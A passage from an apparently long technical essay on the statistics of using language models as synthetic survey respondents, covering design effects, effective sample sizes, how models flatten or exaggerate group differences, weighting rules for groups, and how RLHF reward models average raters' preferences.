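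That is a good trade here, because the weights removed an error of 14 points in the share who agree. With 1,000 raters, these weights add as much to the expected squared error as a bias of 1.4 points would, so they would make the estimate less accurate if they removed a smaller bias than that. With 100 raters, the threshold is 4.4 points.

Duplicating labels reduces precision as much as weighting them does, but the loss is harder to see. Using each older rater's answers five times turns 1,000 labels into 1,800, but the copies add no information, and the effective sample size is only about 559. Software that counts the rows will report a margin of error that is much too small.

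Kish's formula is only an approximation when the weights are related to the answers. If we treat the number of raters in each age group as fixed, the exact design effect is 1.77 for "neutral", 1.49 for "agree" and 1.84 for "disagree". It is lower for "agree" because age explains some of the variation in that answer, and fixing the group sizes removes that part. It is higher for "disagree" because the older raters, who have the large weights, are evenly split on it. Design effects can therefore differ between options of the same question, and even more between surveys. In a United Nations handbook chapter, Lê and co-authors warn against automatically reusing one survey's design effect to plan another.

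### Margins of error in two real surveys

A survey's design effect can be estimated from its published margin of error. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* reports a margin of 1.4 points for a survey of 9,750 American adults conducted between May 26 and June 1, 2026. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 0.99 points. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these margins, about 2, so the survey is as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 4,900 people. Pew had already trimmed the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles to limit the loss of precision.

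The table adds figures from Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026). The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from Pew's rounded margins of error.

| Survey and group | Respondents | Margin (points) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, all adults | 9,750 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4,900 |
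| Panel, ages 18 to 29 | 835 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 540 |
| Reference survey, all adults | 5,511 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3,000 |
| Reference survey, men 18 to 29 | 229 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Reference survey, women 18 to 29 | 299 | 7.1 | 1.6 | 190 |

The design effect is smaller within age groups, probably because some of the weighting corrects the mix of ages, which doesn't matter when everyone is about the same age. But the groups are so small that their margins of error are still wide. If half the young men in the sample support a policy, the true share could easily be from 42% to 58%. A gap between young men and young women would have to be about 11 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. A developer who trains a model to reproduce young men's answers to the nearest point is mostly fitting that error.

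### Many answers from few people

Kish's second formula applies when answers come in clusters, such as several ratings from each rater. Let there be n answers in clusters of m, with a correlation of ρ between any two answers from the same cluster. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean, (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], so

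design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.2. If 100 people give 50 ratings each, the design effect is 10.8 and the 5,000 ratings have an effective sample size of 463. If 1,000 people give five ratings each, the design effect is 1.8 and the effective sample size is 2,778. More ratings from the same 100 people could never raise the effective sample size above 100/0.2 = 500. In practice, ρ depends on the task and is probably higher when people judge replies about politics than when they check arithmetic.

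When a dataset had both unequal weights and clusters, Kish multiplied the two design effects. If the 1,000 raters in the earlier example each give ten ratings, the combined design effect is 1.77 × 2.8, or about 5, and the 10,000 ratings count as about 2,000.

Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derived this product from a model in which every answer has the same variance, any two answers from the same cluster have the same correlation, and answers from different clusters are uncorrelated. They call Kish's formula conservative, meaning that the true design effect is no larger. However, their proof requires a weighted average of the cluster sizes to equal the ordinary average, as it does when all clusters are the same size.

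The formula can greatly overstate the effective sample size if a few people do most of the rating. Imagine that 90 people give 10 ratings each and another ten people give 410 each. The average is still 50, so Kish's formula gives the same effective sample size of 463. But with equal weights, the derivation by Gabler and colleagues requires the average cluster size across ratings, not across people. This is Σm²/Σm, where m is the number of ratings each person gives, and here it equals 338. The design effect is then 68, and the effective sample size of the 5,000 ratings is only 73.

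### A thousand answers from one model

Answers from a language model can also be treated as a cluster, because they all share the model's errors. In this case, ρ is the model's typical squared error as a fraction of the variance in individual people's answers. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand draws from one model have an effective sample size of 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1) = 9.9. A million draws would count as about 10, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents on older questions, as described earlier, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.04.

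Someone auditing an assistant is sampling from the assistant's own replies. Separate draws are then independent, and a thousand of them estimate the frequency of a given answer to within about 3 percentage points. The same thousand replies can still be equivalent to a very small sample of public opinion.

Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If ten models are each worth 23 respondents and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, their average is worth 23 × 10/(1 + 9 × 0.7) = 32 respondents, and adding more such models could never raise this above 33. Bang and colleagues derive a similar limit for combinations of models. They also cite Zerhoudi, who found across six models that agreement can hide shared errors.

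Biases shared by every answer are a problem in human data too. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample mean is exactly

d × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the share of the population in the dataset, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and d is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes them. Random sampling keeps d close to zero. Setting the squared error equal to σ²/n, the variance for a simple random sample of n people, gives an effective sample size of f/[(1 − f)d²].

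Meng estimated d at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With this value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of this size. If half the population agrees with a policy, and 1.05% of those people and 0.95% of everyone else respond, d is 0.005 and the estimate is 2.5 percentage points too high. A million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's 100 million users would be just as unreliable if satisfied users were that much more likely to leave a rating.

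Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His formula accounts for who ends up in the dataset, but not for errors in their recorded answers. Synthetic respondents usually represent a good mix of people but give wrong answers. Whether the mix or the answers are wrong, the bias stays the same as the dataset grows, while the calculated margin of error shrinks.

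Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tested this for the polling company Verasight in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They took profiles from census data and added political attitudes predicted from about 15,000 real interviews. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions. Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. On an evenly split yes/no question, a random sample of about 37 people would have an average error of that size.

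Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in synthetic respondents doing badly. Another company might build a more accurate system, but adding synthetic respondents would not remove that system's bias either.

The errors varied widely by question. Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 real respondents to estimate how much error sampling alone would produce. The synthetic poll's error was close to that level on voting intentions for Congress (1.8 points) and approval of Trump (2.1 points), but it was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about American strikes in Venezuela. A combination of GPT and Claude did no better overall. In an earlier test of GPT-5.2 on 52 mostly nonpolitical questions, the average error was 14.5 points.

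The error was 6.6 points overall, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model's estimates for Democrats and Republicans were each too close to an even split, whereas the simulations by Bang and colleagues exaggerated the gap between the parties.

### How many people a model is worth

Someone who uses synthetic answers still needs an honest margin of error. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, get one by limiting the number of answers they use. From k synthetic answers with a standard deviation of s, they calculate the interval

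mean ± z × s × √(C/k),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and C is a number above 1 that widens the interval. If k is small, the interval is too wide to be useful. If k is large, the interval closes in on the model's average instead of the public's. In one of their illustrations, 40% of people say yes but the model says yes 60% of the time, and the interval misses the true value once k reaches about 18.

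They choose k using questions that people have already answered, increasing it until the intervals miss the human average on more than 2.5% of the questions. They want to miss the true value at most 5% of the time, but they halve the threshold because the human averages are themselves estimates. The largest k that stays within the 2.5% limit, divided by C, is the number of people the model is worth.

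In one analogy, the model is a call centre with a hidden pool of real people, and each query goes to one of them at random. Repeated queries reveal the pool's average opinion very precisely, but the pool is still a small sample of the public.

GPT-4o was about as informative as a sample of 58 people on 385 questions from OpinionQA, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was as informative as a sample of around 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

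The figure of 58 also measures only how well GPT-4o estimates an average. Huang and colleagues converted the five answer options to scores and tested whether the interval contained the public's average score. In the running example, a model that always answers 3 would pass this test for any k, because its average is exactly right. Their proof that the method recovers the size of the hidden pool covers only yes/no questions, where the average determines the distribution.

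Huang and colleagues' result depends on the questions where the model is nearly at its worst, while Bang and colleagues use the average squared error across whole distributions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable either.

### Adding predictions to a real survey

Predictions can make a human survey more precise without replacing it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied a method called prediction-powered inference to 83 questions from two American surveys. It needs a survey with real answers and a much larger file, such as census data, that contains the same characteristics but no answers. A model predicts everyone's answer in both. The estimate is

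average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey.

If the model's predictions are 10 points too high everywhere, the second term is 10 points lower and the bias cancels. The survey is needed only to estimate the part of people's answers that the model can't predict. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance in answers and the large file is big enough, a survey of n people has an effective sample size of about n/(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.10 increases the effective sample size by about 11%.

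The average gains were modest:

| Source of the predictions | Gain for health questions | Gain for opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

For the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents, a 2.8% gain in effective sample size is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews. The language models were small or old by current standards, but a better model can't predict differences that the profiles don't capture. In the European data described earlier, profiles explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers, so even the best possible prediction from those profiles would raise the effective sample size by only 24%.

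Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 answers.

The method still relies on the survey representing the target population, so it doesn't correct for people who refuse to take part. It also estimates averages, so a developer who wants a distribution would have to apply it to each option's share separately.

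Bang and colleagues' measure suggests another way to combine the two sources. With the best choice of weights, a prediction worth r respondents and an independent random sample of n people are together worth n + r. A model worth 23 respondents increases the effective sample size of a survey of 1,000 by about 2%, and that of a survey of 50 by nearly half. Bang and colleagues also found that the strongest models predicted much better when given real answers from the same survey.

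### Noise floors

Sampling error also affects the distance between a model and a group of people. Even a model that matched the running example's population exactly would be some distance from any sample of it. For an effective sample size of n, the average total variation distance is approximately

½ × √(2/π) × Σ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n) = 0.63/√n.

Multiplying a standard error by √(2/π) converts it into an average absolute error. The table shows the result for several sample sizes, assuming that each group has the running example's distribution, (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40). It also includes the model that spreads its answers evenly over the five options.

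| Effective sample size | Perfect model | Uniform model | One half of the sample against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 150 (young men in Pew's reference survey) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4,900 (Pew's whole panel survey) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The perfect model appears more than five times as far from young men as from the public, even though it matches both exactly. A researcher who didn't correct these distances would conclude that the model represents young men badly. One solution is to draw samples with the same effective size from every group before comparing the groups.

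Noise hardly changes the uniform model's average distance, because its errors are so large that chance rarely reverses their direction. Small samples therefore make good models look worse while barely affecting bad ones, so the gap between them looks smaller.

Researchers can estimate this noise floor with the split-half comparison described earlier. If people gave several answers each, researchers have to split the sample by person, or the halves will look more alike than two independent samples would. The distance between the halves is about twice the average distance for a perfect model, because each half has only half the people and both halves are noisy. For the young men, the halves are 0.10 apart, so a perfect model would average about 0.05. A model at 0.09 is almost twice that far from the target, even though 0.09 is less than the distance between the halves.

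Squared error is easier to correct. Sampling adds V/n to it on average, where V = Σpₖ(1 − pₖ) and n is the effective sample size, so a researcher can estimate that amount and subtract it. In the running example, with an effective sample size of 150, the amount is 0.66/150 = 0.0044.

Sampling the model's answers instead of reading its probabilities directly also adds noise. With five answers per question, as in one of the studies described earlier, even a perfect model would be 0.28 from the true distribution on average. With 1,000 answers, the average distance would fall to 0.02.

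## How subgroups disappear from a matched total

Suppose 3% of a population belongs to a group in which 90% of people agree with a policy, while only 30% of everyone else agrees. Overall agreement is 0.03 × 90 + 0.97 × 30 = 31.8%. A model that gives everyone a 30% chance of agreeing underestimates overall agreement by 1.8 percentage points and the group's agreement by 60.

A group's error counts towards the total only in proportion to the group's size, so a model can be badly wrong about a small group and still look good overall. It can even reverse the group's opinion and still match the total. Suppose a group makes up 3% of the population, and 90% of the group agrees with a statement, compared with 30% of everyone else. The total is then 31.8%. If the model gives the group a 10% chance of agreeing and everyone else 32.5%, the total still rounds to 31.8%, because adding 2.5 points to the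 majority cancels an error of 80 points in the minority.

The first model's error is too small to detect in the total but large enough to detect in the group. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error for the total is 2.9 points, which is larger than the model's error of 1.8 points. The sample would include only about 30 members of the group, with a margin of error of around 11 points, but the model's error for the group is 60 points.

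Counting correct predictions about individuals can also hide the group. In this population, a model that answers "disagree" for everyone is right for 68% of people but only 10% of the group. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports this kind of accuracy for digital twins, which are synthetic respondents that each copy one real person. In a public dataset of over 2,000 people and 500 questions, the twins gave the right answer 72% of the time, which was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Such figures don't show whether the errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on a few groups.

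### Population Fidelity

In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) propose three scores for errors that a pooled comparison misses. They divide the population into cells and compare the survey's distribution for each cell, sᵢ, with the model's, mᵢ. They use the normalized Wasserstein distance, W, throughout.

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average of W(sᵢ, mᵢ) over all cells, with every cell counting equally.
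- Adaptability measures whether groups differ from each other by the right amount. Let A be the median of W(mᵢ, mⱼ) over all pairs of cells, divided by the median of W(sᵢ, sⱼ). If A is below 1, the model makes groups too alike, and if it is above 1, too different. The score is A or 1/A, whichever is smaller, so halving the differences and doubling them both score 0.5.
- Structure measures whether the right groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the model's list of pairwise distances and the survey's, with negative values set to 0. A score of 1 means that the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the survey, from most alike to least alike.

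The overall fidelity score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Da Silva and colleagues separately report center alignment, which compares the average of all the model's cells with the average of all the survey's cells.

They illustrate the scores with three groups of equal size, A, B and C, whose opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 follow bell curves with means of 4, 5 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Three imaginary models all reproduce the pooled distribution exactly. The first gives every group the pooled distribution. The second sorts the same answers into three narrower groups with means of 3.34, 5.00 and 6.66. The third swaps the opinions of groups B and C.

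| Model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens the groups | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates the groups | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Swaps B and C | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy and center alignment don't distinguish these models, but the other two scores do. However, the structure score can miss swapped groups. By the same formulas, a model that swaps A and C, the two groups that disagree most, would have a fidelity of 0.95, higher than any model in the table. The distances between pairs keep the same order and size, so adaptability and structure are both perfect, and accuracy only falls to 0.87. Using these scores for opposed political camps therefore also requires checking which side of the question the model puts each camp on.

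### Machine bias and the survey average

The human data come from an earlier study by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, *Machine Bias* (2025), which compared models with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided respondents from five countries and three waves by sex, age, education, employment and marital status, which gave 687 cells for three of the questions and 639 for ideology.

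Boelaert and colleagues found that a model's answers varied so little between groups that it was accurate mainly for those that happened to be near its usual answer. They named this machine bias. An ordinary social bias would favour the same groups each time, but here the favoured groups changed with the model and the topic. On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in the answers of Mixtral-8x7B. In some cases, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained 93% to 95% of the variation in the model's error.

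Da Silva and colleagues reproduced this study and added seven newer models. Six were open-weight models, each tested in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions, and the seventh was GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of reading the answers, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of these combinations.

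Most of that accuracy required no knowledge of the groups. A baseline that predicted the survey average for every group scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. It did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations, and in 52 of them the model's average error was more than twice the baseline's. The baseline's fidelity score is 0 because it treats all groups alike.

There were better results on individual questions. GPT-5.6 Terra reached a fidelity of 0.73 on religious attendance, but only 0.27 on political ideology.

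Sampling noise must account for part of the low structure scores. The happiness cells contain 39 people on average, and two random samples of 39 from the same population would typically differ by 9 points on an evenly split yes/no question. Even a perfect model would therefore score below 1. But noise affects both the survey average and the models, so it doesn't explain why the average was more accurate than the models.

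Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned the six open models on Mexican answers to other questions from the same survey, using a single target answer for each question. Within Mexico, center alignment rose by an average of 0.038, while fidelity fell by 0.010. Median adaptability among Mexican groups fell from 0.62 to 0.42. A developer who measured only center alignment would have reported an improvement, even though the training also made Mexicans look more alike.

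*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that, across a wider range of subjects, giving every group the survey's average answer was also more accurate than having models answer as each group. The study compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Ratto also worked on *Population Fidelity*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

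Simple algebra shows why the survey average is hard to beat as an estimate for each group. Suppose a group's true share differs from the total by d, and a model gets the total right but multiplies every such gap by k. The model's error for the group is |k − 1| × |d|, while the survey average's error is |d|. The model therefore does worse than the average if it more than doubles the gaps (k > 2) or reverses them (k < 0). A model with gaps of the right size can still do worse if the error in its total is larger than the groups' true gaps.

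Even so, the survey average is unsuitable for simulating groups, because it removes the differences between them by design, and it doesn't exist for questions that pollsters haven't asked.

### Groups that look too alike

The best evidence on flattening comes from *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026). The study used 1,000 respondents from a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 Americans from an international survey on national identity. Eleven open-weight models predicted each person's answers to other questions from eight of their earlier answers, with or without 15 facts about the person. For comparison, a logistic regression trained on other people's answers to the question made the same predictions from the same information.

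The researchers found about 1,300 differences of at least 5 points between groups in each survey. When given the full profile, the median model produced differences about a fifth of the real size in both surveys. The regression produced differences that were 74% of the real size in the Pew survey and 55% in the other. The median model reproduced 42% of the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 23% when given only the earlier answers. About one in nine of the differences that models produced were in the wrong direction.

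Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say that the federal government should not make reducing inequality a priority. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though they were told each person's race. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

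The median model reproduced 76% of group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, so the person's answers and profile contained information about attitudes that the models did not use.

To find out where the models' group differences came from, Wang and colleagues gave the model each respondent's answers with another person's profile, chosen at random. The median model still reproduced 36% of the real differences in the Pew survey when they grouped its predictions by the profile in the prompt, but 12% when they grouped them by the respondents' true characteristics. In one example, people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The model produced a 51-point gap between profiles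 listing those incomes, but only a 2-point gap between people who actually had them.

The models were mostly responding to the label, which weakens a common way of validating synthetic respondents. A researcher who checks that a simulation reproduces a known gap between rich and poor may only be testing whether the model has learned the stereotype. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found that models reacted to every demographic field in the prompt, including in ways the human data did not support.

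Larger models flattened the differences between groups less, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of those differences in the Pew survey, compared with 82% for the regression. The eleven open models also missed the totals by 22 to 51 points, so their averages were far from matching.

### Groups that look too different

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found the opposite problem in models that did match the totals. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. When the models gave probabilities for each answer, their pooled distributions for the American questions were very close to the human ones, with Jensen-Shannon divergences between 0.011 and 0.023. Weighting the groups by population made almost no difference.

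Chen and colleagues also measured η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in answers that group membership explains. Their stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human one. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Among real people, the share with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. For attitudes to gender roles, η² was about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

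They also measured how this would affect someone choosing which group to target. When Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap on American questions and 2.5 times on international ones. The most extreme group in the simulation was the wrong one in 50% of American cases and 72% of international ones. On whether government should take more responsibility for providing for people, answers differed across education levels by less than 5 points among real respondents but by 74 points in the simulation.

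Small samples probably inflate some of these gaps. The human figures come from the full surveys, while the models answered for only about 100 people per question. If seven groups of 14 people all had the same true share of 50%, the highest and lowest observed shares would still be about 36 points apart on average. But chance can't explain the η² of 0.67 for banks, because with seven groups and 100 people it would produce an η² of only about 0.06.

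Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion about digital twins of its own panelists. According to Wang and colleagues, Pew gave a language model each panelist's profile and earlier answers, asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person, and compared the results by race, age and party. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they add that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal. Both errors would follow if the model gave nearly every member of a group that group's typical answer.

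According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the polling company Verasight had earlier found in its first test that synthetic samples came within about four points of the real total on frequently asked political questions. But within subgroups, the error averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest.

### Can both be right?

Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "flatten." Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in a paper on language models that replace human participants, use it to mean making the members of a group look more uniform than they are. *Necessary for What?* uses it to mean shrinking the differences between groups. A model can flatten groups in the first sense while exaggerating the differences between them, as with the simulated partisans described earlier.

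Whether a model flattens or stereotypes groups can also depend on the measure. Suppose the variance in people's answers is 100, with 5 coming from differences between groups and 95 from differences within them. A model halves every gap between groups, which cuts the between-group variance to a quarter, or 1.25. It also cuts the within-group variance to 5. Group membership then explains 1.25/6.25 = 20% of the variance in the model's answers, up from 5% in people's, so the model stereotypes the groups by this measure even though it flattens the gaps between them.

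This can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found exaggerated gaps as well as an exaggerated η². The way the model chooses its answers may explain more. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a policy, and a model estimates both figures correctly. If it always gives the more likely answer, its responses will show everyone in the first group agreeing and no one in the second, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If the true figures are 70% and 55%, the same model answers "agree" for everyone, and a gap of 15 points disappears. Always choosing the more likely answer exaggerates the gap when the two groups' majorities disagree and erases it when they agree.

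The table groups the results by how the models answered. The figures for Bang and colleagues come from their simulation of American partisans, described earlier.

| Study | How the models answered | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Probabilities of each answer | About a fifth of the real size |
| Morris and colleagues | Stated probabilities | Too small between parties |
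| Da Silva and colleagues | Token probabilities | Too small in 21 of 24 cases |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Sampled answers | Too small in 22 of 28 cases |
| Bang and colleagues | Chosen answers | Up to 2.2 times the real size between parties |
| Chen and colleagues | Single answers | Typically 1.3 to 4.7 times the real size |

The pattern mostly fits the evidence. It would explain why the digital twins in Morris and colleagues' study pulled both parties towards an even split while other simulated partisans were too far apart. But when Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of single answers, the median stereotyping index stayed positive for every model, and da Silva and colleagues found that sampled answers were only slightly more likely to exaggerate the differences.

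In their study, the topic of the question mattered more. The original models made groups too alike in all 26 cases on happiness and political ideology, but exaggerated the differences in 9 of 26 cases on religious attendance and social trust. In only one of those nine cases did the models' group differences correlate above 0.1 with the real ones, so most of the extra variation was between the wrong groups. Ratto also found that models compressed or exaggerated differences depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

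Wang and colleagues found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances better than differences in attitudes, which conflicts with Ratto's finding that models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience. Perhaps the models do well on savings because the prompt includes income, which almost determines the answer, whereas nothing in a profile shows how hard it is for someone to see a doctor. This is a guess until someone tests both kinds of question with the same models.

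Developers therefore can't correct these errors with one adjustment. Halving every gap would help on questions where a model doubles them, but would increase the error on questions where the gaps are already a fifth of their real size. It also wouldn't correct the direction of reversed gaps.

### Three ways to weight groups

A developer who can't get every group right has to decide which errors matter most. One option is to weight the model's error for each group by that group's share of the population and minimize the sum. Another is to weight all groups equally and minimize the average error across groups. The third is to minimize the largest error for any group, which prioritizes the worst-served group.

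The choice matters most when a model gives everyone the same distribution, as an assistant does if it knows nothing about its users. The table shows the best single percentage agreeing for the model to give in the opening example, where 90% of a small group (3% of people) agree and 30% of everyone else does. On a yes/no question, the absolute error equals the total variation distance.

| Rule | Best share, squared error | Best share, absolute error |
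|---|---|---|
| Proportional weights | 31.8% | 30% |
| Equal weights, two groups | 60% | Anything from 30% to 90% |
| Equal weights, majority split into two groups | 50% | 30% |
| Worst-served group first | 60% | 60% |

The case for proportional weights is that each person counts once. With squared error, they also give the correct total. But they give small groups very little influence, and with absolute error the 3% have none. In that case, the model that gives everyone 30% is the best possible answer to the problem the developer set.

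Equal weights prevent this. They suit a researcher who wants to compare groups, since an error about the smallest group distorts a comparison as much as an error about the largest. However, each member of the 3% then has 32 times the influence of anyone else. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Splitting the majority into men and women with identical opinions moves the best share from 60% to 50%.

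The weights sometimes hardly matter. When da Silva and colleagues weighted cells by their number of respondents instead of equally, mean accuracy changed only from 0.775 to 0.773. This is reassuring about their method, but it is little evidence about cases where one small group differs sharply from everyone else.

Putting the worst-served group first prevents a developer from improving the score by sacrificing a minority. Splitting the majority doesn't affect the score either. MaxMin-RLHF, a training method covered in the next section, applies the same principle to people's preferences between answers. The main drawback is that the most extreme groups determine the result, whatever their size. If the group in the example made up 0.03% of the population instead of 3%, the best share would still be 60%. Improvements for any other group also don't count, and the worst-served group tends to be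 one with a small sample. If a perfect model were tested on an evenly split question against 20 groups of 50 respondents each, it would appear to be off by about 15 points for the worst group through chance alone.

A simulator can avoid much of this conflict by giving each group its own distribution. The developer can weight the groups equally when scoring the simulator, or score it on its worst group, and still combine the groups' answers in proportion to population. Equal weights in the total would overstate support, giving 60% for a policy that 31.8% of people support.

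An assistant that describes public opinion has some of the same freedom. If a user asks what people think of the policy, the assistant can say that about a third agree and that one group strongly supports it. It has to choose a single share only if it expresses one opinion at a time, as if it were a member of the public.

### Intersecting groups

All three rules need a list of groups, and people belong to many groups at once. Suppose a population is split by age and education into four cells of equal size. A policy has 80% support among young graduates and older non-graduates, and 40% support in the other two cells. Support is then 60% among young people, older people, graduates and non-graduates. A model that gives 60% for every cell gets a perfect score under any of the three rules, both for the total and for each of these four groups, but it is wrong by 20 points in every cell.

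Scoring every cell soon becomes impossible as more characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education, five racial or ethnic groups, three income bands and three kinds of employment make 1,080 cells, so a survey of 5,000 people would average fewer than five in each. Boelaert and colleagues merged rare profiles until each cell had at least 20 respondents. Merging makes the estimates more stable, but it puts people with unusual combinations of characteristics into larger groups before anyone compares them with a model.

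Multilevel regression, described earlier, keeps small cells separate but pulls their estimates towards the average. Suppose 27 of the 30 members of the opening example's group agree in a survey of 1,000 people. The simple pooling formula given there, with the same pooling strength (κ = 12), estimates the group's support at 73% instead of 90%. A model trained to match that estimate would appear exactly right while understating the group's support by 17 points.

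The regression would pull the estimate less if it had better predictors or if more people in the group were interviewed. If neither is possible, the developer can at least choose in advance which intersections matter for the intended use and recruit enough people in them to measure. For a simulator of pension reform, one such intersection might be older people without a degree. For the remaining cells, it is more honest to report that the model's performance can't be measured with the survey than to count them as matched.

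## Averaging in models trained on human preferences

Developers usually train assistants on comparisons between replies, and rarely on survey answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show raters two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, which averages the raters' preferences. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that score highly. This last step can make the model almost always give the kind of reply that only a small majority of raters preferred.

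### One score for everybody

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two replies, the predicted share of raters who prefer a is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, d = r(a) − r(b), and equals σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Training minimizes the average of −log P over raters' choices. If a share p of raters chose a, the average for this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)), which is lowest when σ(d) = p. A 60/40 split therefore produces a difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

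With only two replies, a reward model's scores reflect the size of the majority but not who belongs to it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the share of raters the fitted model predicts will prefer a reply is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by how much of the feedback comes from each group. In the previous section's opening example, 90% of a small group agreed with a policy, but only 31.8% of the whole population did. If raters prefer replies they agree with, a model fitted to the whole population scores the reply supporting the policy 0.76 below the opposing reply, while a model fitted to the small group alone would score it 2.20 above. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the mismatch between the fitted model and a group's preferences, which rises as those preferences become more distinctive and the group's share of the feedback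 shrinks.

Some datasets lose the split in raters' votes even before training. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), developers typically reduce several raters' votes on a pair of responses to a single majority label, so 60/40 becomes 100/0. In the three datasets with human raters examined in the paper, the majority averaged only 63%, 74% and 84% of the votes.

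### A mild majority against an intense minority

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that when hidden context exists and every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting. Here, a reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

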